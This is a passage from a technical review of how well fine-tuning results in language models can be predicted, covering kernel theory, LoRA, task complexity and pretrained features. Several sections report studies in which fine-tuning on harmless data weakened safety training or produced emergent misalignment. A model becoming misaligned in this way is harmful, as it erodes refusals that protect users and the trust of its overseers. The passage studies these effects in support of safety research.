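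The experiments again use RoBERTa-base, this time with low-rank updates. On SST-2, the strongest penalty reduced the distance the weights moved from 2.519 to 0.292, but the gap between the real and linear outputs only fell from 2.791 to 1.712. The weakest penalty also reduced the distance, to 1.589, but the gap grew to 3.397. Small weight changes are therefore an unreliable sign of linearity, as they were of small spillover. Moderate penalties barely reduced accuracy. The strongest lowered it from 91.6% to 89.3% on SST-2 and from 79.7% to 74.6% on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical.

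Where the linear theory holds well enough, the kernel can be used before training to forecast accuracy after fine-tuning. The same researchers computed it on just 32 examples and took its condition number, roughly the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. Across four tasks, a lower condition number correlated with higher accuracy after fine-tuning. For a large set of restaurant reviews, the measurement took 245 seconds, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. Within a single task, however, the condition number did not reliably show which weights to train. On CoLA, one choice of weights had a fifth of the condition number of another but a slightly higher loss on new examples. Four tasks are also very few for a correlation, and the forecast applies only to the trained task.

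These measurements come mostly from one small model on classification tasks, so they don't show how long the fine-tuning of a large chat model stays linear. There are also theoretical reasons to doubt that fine-tuning stays linear in long runs. Malladi and colleagues derived their kernel for Adam only for early training, and they cite concurrent work that found that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large.

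### When one stage follows another

If one stage of post-training changes the kernel, a forecast for the next stage needs the new kernel.

A diagonal linear network with two weights makes a small example. On an input (x₁, x₂) it returns w₁²x₁ + w₂²x₂, and its kernel is

K(x, x′) = 4(w₁²x₁x₁′ + w₂²x₂x₂′)

Suppose pretraining left w₁² at 1 and w₂² at 0.1. A developer first trains the network to return 1 on the input (0, 1). This raises w₂² to 1 without changing w₁², and the kernel formula predicts every resulting output correctly. But the two coordinates now have equal weight in the kernel, whereas the first previously had ten times the weight of the second. The developer then trains the network to return 3 on the input (1, 1), where it currently returns 2. The output on (0, 1) rises from 1 to 1.5, but a prediction using the kernel from θ0 would have been 1.09.

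So a theory can pass every test of its predictions in one stage of fine-tuning and fail in the next. After the first stage, a developer can measure the kernel again. But forecasting the whole sequence in advance requires a theory of how the kernel changes, because the formula gives the outputs after the first stage and not the gradients needed to compute the new kernel. That theory would again start from θ0.

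### Curvature and the loss of safety training

Developers particularly want later training stages to preserve the effects of safety training, but fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens them. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation based on the Fisher information matrix F, which records how strongly small weight changes alter the model's response probabilities. Near θ0, the weights after safety training, a weight change Δ lowers the average log-probability of good responses by about ½ Δ · FΔ. If F is large in only a few directions, a random weight change should do almost no harm, because nearly all of it will lie in the billions of other directions.

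The researchers then make three assumptions, which together they call the alignment instability condition:

- F is indeed concentrated in a few sensitive directions.
- The fine-tuning gradient g is at first almost at right angles to those directions, with a component of at most ε.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of training towards them, with an acceleration of at least γ.

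They also assume that the model starts out giving exactly the ideal responses, which an appendix relaxes, and that training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps. After training time t, the weights have moved by

θ(t) − θ0 = −t g + ½ t² H g + …

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. In the sensitive directions, the term in t contributes at most εt and the term in t² at least ½γt². The harm is half the square of this movement, if one weights each direction by its sensitivity. When ε is negligible, the harm is therefore at least about γ²t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies this minimum by 16. The fourth-power law holds only for an early stretch of training. The bound is empty until t exceeds 2ε/γ, and later the omitted terms take over.

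The fourth-power law depends on curvature, but it is no reason to reject the linear theory. The curvature is in the loss, and a squared loss is curved even when the model's outputs are exactly linear in its weights. Suppose that the outputs on two training inputs, with gradients (2, 1) and (1, −1), both have to fall by 1, and that safety depends on the output for a third input, with gradient (0, 1). The first small step moves the weights in the direction (−3, 0), which leaves the safety output unchanged. But training removes the error on one input faster than on the other, so their effects on the safety output stop cancelling. By the end, the weights have moved by (−2/3, 1/3) and the safety output has risen by 1/3, exactly as the kernel formula predicts. The law does give conditional support to the argument about pretrained models, because F, ε and γ all depend on the starting weights as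 well as the new task.

Max Springer and colleagues left most of the mechanism untested. They estimated F from 100 safe responses and found that a few directions dominated, but if each response supplies one gradient, the estimate cannot have more than 100 non-zero eigenvalues anyway. They did not measure γ, because that required too much computation, and they did not compare the fourth power with any fine-tuning run. They did test an overlap score, Δ · FΔ, where Δ is the weight change after fine-tuning. When they trained all the weights, the score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the harmless ones, but with low-rank updates it showed no clear relation to harm. They present the score as a way to assess risk in advance, but it can't be computed until the model has been fine-tuned.

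Fine-tuning on the same data changed two models by very different amounts. The researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 school mathematics problems, and another model scored their answers to harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The Qwen model's score rose from 1.24 to 3.42, while the Llama model's rose only from 1.11 to 1.38. Both models already had safety training, but they differ in size and in much else, so the comparison cannot show which property of the starting weights caused the difference.

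### Longer pretraining

Fine-tuning several snapshots of a single pretraining run in the same way isolates θ0 better. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) did this in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* with OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. The snapshots kept improving on standard benchmarks as pretraining went on, so before fine-tuning, the one that had seen 3 trillion tokens looked like a better choice than the one that had seen 2.3 trillion. But after fine-tuning on assistant conversations, it did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion snapshot at following instructions and about 2% worse on a set of science questions. It was roughly level with the snapshot at 1.5 trillion.

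Since the learning rate falls over a pretraining run, the snapshots also differed in their final learning rates. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained small models of 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The noise damaged predictions on general text more in models that had been pretrained for longer. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also damaged these models' predictions more.

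One possible explanation comes from a two-layer linear network, which learns the features of its pretraining task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength σ lowers the loss by σ², but it also increases the loss caused by noise in the weights by about 2dv²σ, where d is the width of the network and v is the size of the noise. Features with σ below 2dv², which the network learns last, therefore increase the noisy network's overall loss.

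In these experiments the data and method stay the same while θ0 varies, and the result changes, which directly supports inherited uncertainty. The experiments don't test whether fine-tuning is linear. The relevant difference between the snapshots is the number of pretraining tokens, which is part of the recipe, so a forecaster might learn the trend from a family of models without looking inside any of them. The forecaster would still need to measure the trend for each family, since the researchers saw no such decline in a 7-billion-weight OLMo model up to 3 trillion tokens. The trend also depends on the fine-tuner's choice of learning rate. A lower rate can avoid the damage to general abilities, though sometimes the model then learns the new task less well.

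### Drift towards an earlier state

If later training partly undoes an earlier stage, a model's history may help predict how further training will change it. Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Safety Reversion Under Fine-Tuning*, tested whether harmless fine-tuning moves a safety-trained model back towards a more permissive earlier state. Nobody had a copy of that state, so they built substitutes by briefly training the Llama-3.1-8B base model to be helpful, without any safety training. They made nine substitutes, using three datasets with three seeds each. For each one, they averaged the activations on a set of harmful prompts and subtracted the safety-trained model's average. The nine differences pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.863 (1 would mean identical directions).

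After fixing this reversion direction, they fine-tuned the safety-trained model on general instructions, mathematics problems or a data-formatting task. In five runs that they trained after settling on the test, movement along the direction made up 29.5% of the activations' path, compared with a 95th percentile of 6.8% under a matched null model. The direction therefore predicted part of the movement, but most of the movement was in other directions. After 100 steps on the general instructions, the share of unsafe answers rose from 2.8% to an average of 24.6%.

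Poppi and Lukas then tried to control the drift. The share of unsafe answers was 5.7% when they added a loss term that opposed movement along the reversion direction, and 48.8% when the term encouraged it. The order was the same in all six models they tried, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Blocking movement along five random directions instead lowered the share of unsafe answers by 9.3 points on average, compared with 9.0 for the reversion direction in the same set of runs, so the results don't single out the reversion direction as the cause. It differs from the random directions in that ordinary fine-tuning follows it and researchers can compute it in advance, whereas they have to try random directions to learn which ones help.

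The study measures activations and does not test linearity. One of its results fits poorly with the curvature argument, in which the path begins at right angles to the sensitive directions and bends towards them later. Poppi and Lukas found an average cosine of 0.436 with the reversion direction after a single training step, and 0.662 after 100. This suggests that some of the drift is there from the start, but it does not refute the curvature argument, which concerns directions in weight space rather than activations.

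The outcome of harmless training depends partly on what the model was like before its safety training, which supports the argument that uncertainty about fine-tuning is inherited from the pretrained model. But the result also weakens that argument somewhat, because the researchers captured some of this dependence in one direction without knowing why pretraining or safety training had produced it. They still needed the base model to do this, and outsiders do not have the base models of most commercial systems.

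Reversion does not always happen, either. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained LLM agents first for safety and then for helpfulness. Compared with models trained only for helpfulness, these models kept most of their gain in safety after the second stage. When the order was reversed, the models ended up much like those trained only for safety, so the early helpfulness training seems to have had little lasting effect. These experiments used different tasks and data from those of Poppi and Lukas, and they do not establish why safety training lasted here but faded there.

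## Low-rank updates and short descriptions

The linear theory allows training to change every weight. Developers often let training change far fewer numbers, sometimes a few thousand in a model with billions, and still get most of the benefit. If the whole change fits in a small file, perhaps studying that file is enough to predict the results of fine-tuning.

### LoRA

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. At each layer, the model multiplies the incoming activation, a list of several thousand numbers, by such a matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed keeping each pretrained matrix W0 fixed and adding the product of two thin matrices:

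W = W0 + BA

LoRA stands for low-rank adaptation. B has as many rows as W0 but only r columns, while A has r rows and as many columns as W0. The developer chooses the rank r, and training adjusts only A and B. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so training begins exactly at θ0.

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. A rank-r update to it has r × (4,096 + 4,096) trainable numbers, so a rank-1 update has 8,192, or one for every 2,048 entries in the matrix. Low-rank updates are often enough for fine-tuning. On eight standard language tasks, Hu and colleagues trained 0.3 million numbers in RoBERTa-base and got an average score of 87.2, compared with 86.4 for training all 125 million. They also found that a rank of one or two was enough for GPT-3, whose matrices can have a rank as high as 12,288.

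For GPT-3, one low-rank update takes up about 35 megabytes, while the full weights take up 350 gigabytes. A developer can therefore store a hundred specialized versions in about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. But the pretrained model takes up 350 of those gigabytes, and the updates can't be used without it.

### Few parameters, low rank and small movement

A fine-tuning update can be small because it has few trained parameters, because it has low rank, or because it moves the weights only a short distance. None of these properties implies another.

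Suppose a developer adds 0.001 to each diagonal entry of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. This change takes one parameter and moves the weights by a distance of 0.064, but it has full rank because it affects activations in every direction. Multiplying a rank-1 update by 1,000 moves the weights 1,000 times as far without changing the update's rank or number of parameters. Low-rank changes can also come from training many parameters. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning tends to produce low-rank changes even when all the weights are trainable. The rank-1 part alone recovered reasoning abilities that would otherwise have required training the full model.

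LoRA grew out of research on how many parameters fine-tuning needs to train. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues showed that a pretrained language model can still learn efficiently when training is restricted to a small random subspace. They fixed a random matrix Π with one row per weight and k columns, set θ = θ0 + Πz, where θ0 is the pretrained weights, and trained only the k numbers in z. The intrinsic dimension of a task is roughly the smallest k at which this still works well. Such an update changes practically every weight, and the change to each weight matrix usually has full rank. The result inspired Hu and colleagues, who developed LoRA, to propose a separate hypothesis, that the changes fine-tuning makes to weight matrices have low rank.

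### What a rank-1 update does to an input

At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ. Suppose fine-tuning changes one matrix in this way and nothing else. If h(x) is the activation that reaches the layer on input x, the layer now produces

(W0 + b aᵀ) h(x) = W0 h(x) + b (a · h(x))

The update adds the same vector b on every input, multiplied by a number, a · h(x), that varies with the input. Because the earlier layers have not changed, h(x) is exactly the activation that the pretrained model would have produced. The later layers turn the added vector into a change in the model's output. For a small update, that change is approximately

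(a · h(x)) (d(x) · b)

where d(x) is the gradient of the model's output with respect to this layer's output. Someone who knows a and b exactly still lacks h(x) and d(x), and both come from the pretrained model.

For example, let a be (0.6, 0.8). A request for code produces the activation (3, 4), and a question about what to do when bored produces (4, −3). The two activations have the same length, but a · h(x) is 5 for the first and 0 for the second, so the update adds 5b to the layer's output on the request and nothing on the question. If pretraining had given the question the activation (4, 3), the product would have been 4.8, and the update would have changed the layer's output almost as much as on the request.

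The update's effect also depends on the later layers. Suppose that on the request for code they raise a harm score by 0.2 for each b added, so that the score rises by 1. On the question about boredom, with its activation of (4, 3), the score rises by 0.96 if the later layers respond to b in the same way, and falls by 0.96 if they respond in the opposite way. The update is the same in both cases, so examining it alone could not show whether the misbehaviour would spread from code to conversation.

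Real models are more complicated. A transformer has an activation for every token in the text, and the effects of an update add up over the tokens. Developers also usually update many matrices at once, so the activations that reach later layers already include the effects of changes to earlier layers. Both facts mean that predicting the result requires knowing more about the network.

A forecaster does not even have a and b before training, and these depend on θ0 too. On a single training example x′, the gradient of the output with respect to the matrix is d(x′) h(x′)ᵀ, which already has rank 1. One step of ordinary fine-tuning on that example therefore makes a rank-1 update in which a is h(x′) and b is a multiple of d(x′). Putting these into the expression above gives a change on x proportional to

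(h(x′) · h(x)) (d(x′) · d(x))

This is the layer's contribution to the kernel K(x, x′). So training on one input affects another to the extent that the pretrained model represents the two inputs similarly at this layer and its later layers respond similarly to changes there.

### LoRA's effect on the kernel

Malladi and colleagues used this factorization to work out what LoRA does to the kernel. Since B starts at zero, a small change to A has no effect on the output at first, so early training acts only through B. The layer's contribution to the kernel becomes

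(A h(x′) · A h(x)) (d(x′) · d(x))

The second factor is unchanged. In the first, LoRA replaces the activations with their images under the random matrix A, which have only r numbers each. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, suitably scaled random projections of this kind approximately preserve inner products if r is large enough. With a high enough rank, LoRA therefore has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning. If training is also linear, LoRA gives nearly the same outputs, and predicting them requires the same facts about θ0.

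The rank needed for this guarantee is high. For N training examples, Malladi and colleagues bound the probability that some kernel entry is off by more than a chosen tolerance by

4N² exp(−(ε² − ε³) r / 4)

where ε sets the tolerance. With 32 examples, the bound exceeds 1 for every rank below 225, whatever the tolerance, and so guarantees nothing. At rank 1 it is never of any use.

The formula for LoRA's kernel is still exact at the start of training, however low the rank. At rank 1 it becomes

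(a · h(x′)) (a · h(x)) (d(x′) · d(x))

where a is a random vector. The pretrained activations and gradients are all still there, and the result now also depends on the random draw of a. So a forecaster who switches from full fine-tuning to rank-1 LoRA needs to know just as much about the pretrained model, plus one more thing about the training run.

Malladi and colleagues also compared the two methods on six of their RoBERTa tasks, with 16 and 64 examples per class. Kernel regression with LoRA's kernel always came within 4 percentage points of regression with the full kernel, and LoRA training came within 5 points of full fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence than comparing the kernel entries would be, because quite different kernels can classify the same examples correctly. The theorem explains LoRA's success only on tasks where full fine-tuning is close to linear. In longer runs, B moves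 away from zero and A begins to change, so the kernel changes too.

### Reasoning with thirteen parameters

At rank 1, LoRA still trains about three million numbers in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, because every matrix gets its own update. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, using a method called TinyLoRA. It uses singular value decomposition to find the two strongest pairs of input and output directions in each pretrained matrix, then fixes a few random ways of recombining them. Training only sets how much of each recombination to add, and many matrices share the same amounts.

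The researchers trained 13 such numbers, 26 bytes in all, in the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised its accuracy from 76% to 91%, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to only 83%. The researchers suggest that in supervised training a model has to learn every detail of a written solution, relevant or not, whereas a right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, which indicates only whether the attempt succeeded.

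The size of the gain is uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives the untrained model's accuracy as 88.2%. The results on harder material are more convincing. Training 13 parameters raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1, while training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2. All the tests were in mathematics, where Morris and colleagues suggest the model may already have had the knowledge it needed and only had to learn to write longer answers.

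The 26 bytes are a short description of the change, but they specify only how to recombine directions that pretraining put in Qwen's matrices. The same numbers would have a different effect on another model's matrices. The update also needed roughly ten times as many parameters in Llama models as in Qwen models to reach the same performance. This may be because the architectures differ, or because Qwen saw similar problems in pretraining.

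### How many bits a task needs

A more general way to measure the size of a change is to count the bits needed to describe it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (ICML 2026) defines the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that achieves that score. The conditional complexity is the length of the shortest such program that can also use a particular model's weights. A task can have low conditional complexity and still be extremely complex without the model.

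No algorithm can compute these lengths in general, so the researchers built programs that each gave an upper bound. Some contained a prompt, some training examples, and others the weights of a LoRA update. The researchers used the model to compress the prompts and examples, which take few bits if the model assigns the text high probability. Decoding them requires the same model. The count included the short script that runs everything, but not standard software libraries.

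The experiments covered three open models on GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and instruction following. Before adaptation, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, just over half a kilobyte, raised the accuracy of the 32-billion-weight Olmo3 model to 72.2%, and a program of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. In translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-weight Olmo3's BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 22.63 to 34.43.

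For the same task, the length of the program needed depended heavily on the starting weights. With random starting weights, the 7-billion-weight Olmo3 never scored above 1.1% on GSM8K, but the pretrained version reached 67.6%. After pretraining alone, SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, needed a program of about 6.2 gigabytes to reach its best score. After post-training, it scored higher, and programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved its score. However, the post-training data included GSM8K's training problems, which may account for part of the difference.

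The 6.2-gigabyte figure is also less informative than it looks, because a program that long need not use the pretrained model at all. Three billion weights at 16 bits each take up about that much space, so the program was probably a complete set of new weights. Nobody has measured how long a program would have to be without access to any model, which the researchers list as a limitation. Including the pretrained weights in the program gives an upper limit, but much shorter programs may exist.

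If a half-kilobyte update turns a model that fails most problems into one that solves most of them, nearly everything that determines how it solves them was already in θ0. The less information an update contains, the more of the resulting behaviour has to come from θ0, so a short description of the update cannot replace knowledge of the pretrained model.

Task complexity also concerns only the score on one task. Two programs of the same length can reach the same score and differ on everything else, so task complexity does not bound spillover. And ordinary training may not find a short program even if one exists. In the experiments by Morris and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large as reinforcement learning did for the same performance.

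### Rank-1 updates and emergent misalignment

Very small updates can also cause emergent misalignment. In 2025, Turner and colleagues induced it with a single rank-1 update and reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour during training. Such a transition would be useful to a forecaster because it might be visible in the two vectors that make up the update.

*An Emergent Mirage* repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with examples of risky financial advice. The rank-1 update made the model give misaligned answers to eight harmless questions. The set-up multiplied this update by a scaling factor of 256, so the update was not designed to keep the weights close to θ0.

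The researchers saved the vectors every five steps and looked for sudden turns in their path. They found one around step 200 of the first round of training, but it did not match the changes in misalignment. When they then trained the model on safe advice and on risky advice again, the vectors turned back and forth many times, whichever way the behaviour was moving. These results do not refute the earlier report, because the researchers used one model and mainly one dataset, and tested the behaviour of only every 25th saved version of the model. But they show that a complete record of the change to a model can be insufficient to tell when its behaviour changes. This would be expected if the behaviour depends on how a and b interact with the rest of the network.

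### Advantages of a short update

A short update is still easier to work with than a change to billions of weights, partly because it has fewer possible outcomes. TinyLoRA improved Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K by about 4 points by training a single number. A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, so a developer could in principle test every model that such training could produce. This would be testing the outcomes rather than predicting them, and it quickly becomes infeasible because 13 such numbers have 2²⁰⁸ combinations. But Morris and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get within 5% of their best performance. If that trend continues, very small updates may become more common.

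Short updates are also easier to inspect. With a rank-1 update, a developer can run the pretrained model on a million prompts, compute a · h(x) for each, and test the prompts on which the update acts most strongly. This is a better way to look for spillover than guessing which questions to ask, but it is possible only after training.

The strongest advantage of a short update is that a developer can constrain it in advance. Suppose the developer fixes the vector a before training and trains only b. If a · h(x) is zero for every token of some input, the model's output on that input cannot change, whatever the training data and however large b becomes. This guarantee does not require the linear theory or an explanation of the activations. The developer can record the activations on a set of inputs whose outputs must not change, such as harmful requests with the correct refusals, and choose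 the vector a at right angles to every recorded activation.

The guarantee is limited because, in a layer with 4,096 dimensions, a can be at right angles to at most 4,095 independent activations, and a few long documents may contain more than that. The developer can protect many more inputs if their activations span only part of the space, which depends on the pretrained model. The update can still change the model's outputs on unprotected inputs, perhaps by a lot.

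Low rank offers no such protection unless a is chosen deliberately. In the subliminal-learning experiments by Feng and colleagues, student models with rank-1 updates picked up the hidden preference for cats most easily.

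## Features that pretraining has already formed

Training a model on one input tends to change its output on other inputs that it represents similarly. Predicting the results of fine-tuning therefore requires knowing which inputs the pretrained model represents alike, and in what respects.

### Stating a fact, reading it and building on it

A feature is a property of the input that the model encodes in its representation, often as a direction in activation space. If a model encodes "in Europe" as a direction w, and h(x) is its activation vector for input x, then w · h(x) is high for Paris and Munich and low for Tokyo. Researchers look for features with a probe, a linear classifier that they fit to the activations for some inputs and test on others. The probe's accuracy on the test inputs measures how well a linear classifier can read the feature from the activations.

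A model can output a fact that is not linearly readable at a given layer. Suppose two models have the activations below for four cities, but differ in which activations belong to which continent.

| Activation | Continent, first model | Continent, second model |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Europe | Europe |
| (1, −1) | Europe | Asia |
| (−1, 1) | Asia | Asia |
| (−1, −1) | Asia | Europe |

In the first model, the first number alone gives the continent. In the second, a city is in Europe if its two numbers have the same sign, so a later layer can compute the continent by multiplying them. Both models can output the correct continent for every city.

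A fine-tuner trains a linear readout at this layer to return 1 for European cities and −1 for Asian ones, using only the cities in the top three rows. In the first model, the readout that fits is the first number, and it correctly returns −1 for the remaining city. In the second model, the only readout that fits is the sum of the two numbers minus 1. It returns −3 for the remaining city, which classifies it as Asian, even though the model can correctly output that the city is in Europe. A readout trained on the product in the later layer would have classified it correctly. Whether fine-tuning builds on a fact can therefore depend on whether, how and where the model encodes it.

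*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering et al., 2021) is an early statement of this idea. It proposes that a fine-tuned model's reliance on a feature depends on how easily a probe can extract the feature from the pretrained model and on how well the feature predicts the right answer in the fine-tuning data.

### Relabelled facts

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested which of a model's facts support further learning. They call these facts "active" and call facts that the model can only recall "inert". They took relations the models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with a random animal. Europe might become crab, and Asia zebra. They then fine-tuned all of a model's weights on sentences about a fictional novel in which, for example, the emblem of Paris is the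 crab. The training sentences never stated the rule linking animals to continents. After training, they asked for the emblems of places left out of the data. To answer "crab" for Munich more often than chance, the model must use something it already encoded about Munich.

For each relation they measured three things:

- **Recall:** how often the pretrained model ranks the right continent above the others.
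- **Linear readability:** how often a probe finds the right continent from the pretrained activation at the end of the place's name, beyond what always guessing the commonest answer would achieve.
- **Generalization:** how often the fine-tuned model gives the right animal for a new place.

They did this for 70 relations in 11 open models, both base and post-trained, with 2 to 27 billion weights. Within each model, relations that were more linearly readable before fine-tuning generalized better after it, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.92. The correlations were still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled jointly for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how often the places or people appear in a large corpus of pretraining text. On one model, they replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts, and the correlation hardly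 changed.

Readability predicted generalization better than recall did. A model could in principle have solved the task through recall alone, by reasoning that Munich is in Europe and that Europe goes with the crab. Every relation that the model recalls well would then have generalized well. Recall did correlate with generalization, at 0.63 to 0.74, but well-recalled relations also tend to be readable, and the correlation fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when readability was held constant.

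The mistakes support the same conclusion. When a fine-tuned model gave the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze translated it back into the original answer, so "zebra" for Munich became Asia. They then matched each mistake to the possible explanations that would produce the same wrong answer. The probe's three highest-ranked answers accounted for 21.5% of the mistakes, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled each model's wrong answers. The pretrained model's own three highest-ranked answers accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. So the fine-tuned models seem to rely partly on the structure that the probe reads, though most of their mistakes have some other source.

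The researchers measured readability but never changed it, so they cannot show that it causes generalization. Something else could cause both, such as how consistently the pretraining text describes places on the same continent. We should also expect a correlation because the animals are only new names for the continents, so the probe and the fine-tuned model learn to sort the same kind of places into the same groups. A grouping that is easy to learn from a few examples should be easy for both. Even so, it is informative that the probe predicts so well which groupings the model will extend to new places, because the probe used only 16 numbers computed from each activation, while fine-tuning could change billions of weights.

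Each correlation compares relations within a single model, so the study provides little evidence about how much the readability of one relation varies between models trained on the same text.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

Yang and Park's 278 city models make that comparison possible, because they differed only in their random seed and ended pretraining with similar losses. Their accuracy on the mixed problems ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees of the true angle. Random guessing would score about 0.06, and always giving the most common angle would score 0.10, so the weakest models had learned nothing that carried over to the mixed problems.

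Models with a lower pretraining loss did somewhat better (r = −0.41), but the loss accounts for only 17% of the variance. To test whether the small remaining differences in loss explained the variation, the researchers fine-tuned 266 of the models for half the usual time, starting from the point in each pretraining run where the loss first came within 0.005 of 0.960. Accuracy still ranged from 0.078 to 0.453. A model's score when fine-tuned from this point correlated at 0.84 with its score when fine-tuned after the full pretraining run, so most of the ranking was already in place.

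Yang and Park picked 43 of the models at random and fine-tuned each one ten times with different seeds. The pretrained model accounted for 74% of the variance in the results, more than random variation in fine-tuning did.

The researchers then looked for a property of the pretrained model that would predict its score. Simple geometric summaries of the activations, such as how many dimensions they occupy or how far apart the two groups of cities lie, had correlations of at most 0.16 with generalization. The researchers also gave each model the text of an angle problem before any fine-tuning and tried to read the correct angle from the activations with a linear map. How well this probe worked had a correlation of 0.32 with later generalization. Pretraining loss had a stronger correlation, but the probe was better at finding the best models. The top tenth by probe performance contained 7 of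 the 15 models that generalized best, while the top tenth by loss contained 2. With so few good models, this difference could be due to chance.

### Changing the representation

Unlike Mehri and Schütze, Yang and Park also changed the representations to test the effect. In a separate version of the experiment, they added a linear function of each city's true coordinates to the model's activations during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Average accuracy on the mixed problems was 0.90, compared with 0.17 for models without the coordinates. Models that received shuffled coordinates, so that each city had a consistent but wrong position, also scored 0.17, even though they solved 87% of new problems of the kind used in training. The improvement therefore depended on the correct geometry, since giving each city a distinctive vector did not help.

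This shows that an ideal map is enough for good generalization. The researchers tested whether the imperfect maps that models form by themselves explain the differences between seeds by copying a map from one model to another. They continued the pretraining of two poor models with an extra penalty, which pulled their activations after the fifth layer towards those of one of the three best models, and kept the penalty on during fine-tuning. The accuracy of the poor models rose from 0.10 and 0.08 to 0.28 and 0.27.

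Copying the teacher's behaviour had no such effect. When the researchers trained the same two models to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, the models' outputs became more like the teacher's, but their accuracy after fine-tuning was only 0.07. Before this training, the teacher and the poor models had already agreed on the most likely next token 81% of the time, which suggests that their outputs revealed little about how the models differed. The result resembles subliminal learning, where a teacher's outputs passed on a preference far more strongly to students with the same pretrained weights as the teacher.

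The copying experiment is limited evidence about θ0, because the penalty had to stay on during fine-tuning. When Yang and Park copied the map and then fine-tuned without the penalty, one model's accuracy reached 0.20 before falling to 0.13, and the other's reached only 0.10. Holding a poor model's own activations in place, without first copying a better map, did not help either. The improvement therefore came from changing both the starting point θ0 and the training procedure T in θ1 = T(θ0, D, s).

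A further test suggests that the content of the copied map still matters. The researchers used each of 274 of the models as a teacher for the same poor model. The poor model's accuracy correlated at 0.70 with the accuracy each teacher reached when a penalty limited changes to its own activations.

They repeated the copying in real language models, using ten versions each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. Versions of the same size differ only in their seed. The fine-tuning data listed the home cities of 400 invented people and the invented country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also listed their country directly. The researchers then tested each version on the countries of the other 160. After ordinary fine-tuning, the versions of Pythia-160M answered between 21% and 32% of these questions correctly, and the versions of Pythia-410M between 30% and 54%. The researchers fine-tuned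 each version only once for this comparison, so some of the spread may come from chance in fine-tuning.

The weakest Pythia-160M's score rose from 0.222 to 0.403 when Yang and Park had it copy the tenth-layer activations of a stronger version, compared with 0.256 when they only held its own activations steady. In two weak versions of Pythia-410M, copying from deep layers beat this control in 22 of 24 settings. Copying from shallow layers added little or nothing, and an earlier trial with layers 8 and 12 of the larger model had failed. One of the two teachers for Pythia-410M had scored only 0.30 in ordinary fine-tuning, but Yang and Park chose it because it reached 0.48 when a penalty limited changes to its activations. Ordinary fine-tuning can evidently fail to use helpful features that a model already has.

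The city world is easier to study than real pretraining because its true geometry is known and has just two dimensions, and the researchers could read a model's whole map of it from one layer. Nobody knows the "true geometry" of harmfulness or good legal reasoning, and a large model may encode such things in many places at once. The city models were also tiny, with six layers and 128 activations per token in each layer. Larger models trained on more varied text might form similar maps whatever their seeds, in which case the differences would shrink. The Pythia results show that copying activations works in somewhat larger models, but not how much seeds matter at the scale of GPT-4o.

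### Reusing features and forming new ones

Fine-tuning can solve a task by reusing features that the model already has or by forming new ones. The city models illustrate the difference. Most of the poor ones learned the training problems as well as the good ones did, but Yang and Park found that models whose weights changed less tended to generalize better (r = −0.40). This suggests that the poor models fitted the data by reshaping their maps of the world in a way that worked for problems within each group of cities but not for problems that mixed the groups.

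The researchers tested this by fine-tuning all 278 models again with a penalty on changes to the fifth-layer activations. With the penalty, scores on new problems of the kind used in training ranged from 0.10 to 0.86 instead of clustering near 0.89. They also predicted accuracy on the mixed problems better, with a correlation of 0.67 instead of 0.51. Models with poor maps could no longer fit the task by reshaping those maps, so they scored worse on the training task itself. A developer who cannot test every kind of input might use such a penalty as a warning, because if a model can't learn the task without changing its features, what it learns may not carry over to other inputs.

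Some features may be hard to form after pretraining. Yang and Park pretrained models on data in which no statement related a city in the Americas to a city elsewhere. These models formed two separate maps, and none of 30 fine-tuning runs rose above 0.205, the researchers' threshold for generalization. The researchers then trained such models on the missing statements before teaching them the angle task, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold. But when they copied in the activations of a model that had seen mixed statements from the start, accuracy reached 0.32. A network of the same size could therefore hold a joint map, but further training on the missing statements did not build one. Longer training or a different learning rate might have done so. Within the range the researchers tried, though, the order of the training data mattered, and a forecaster who knew only what the data contained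 would have missed this effect.

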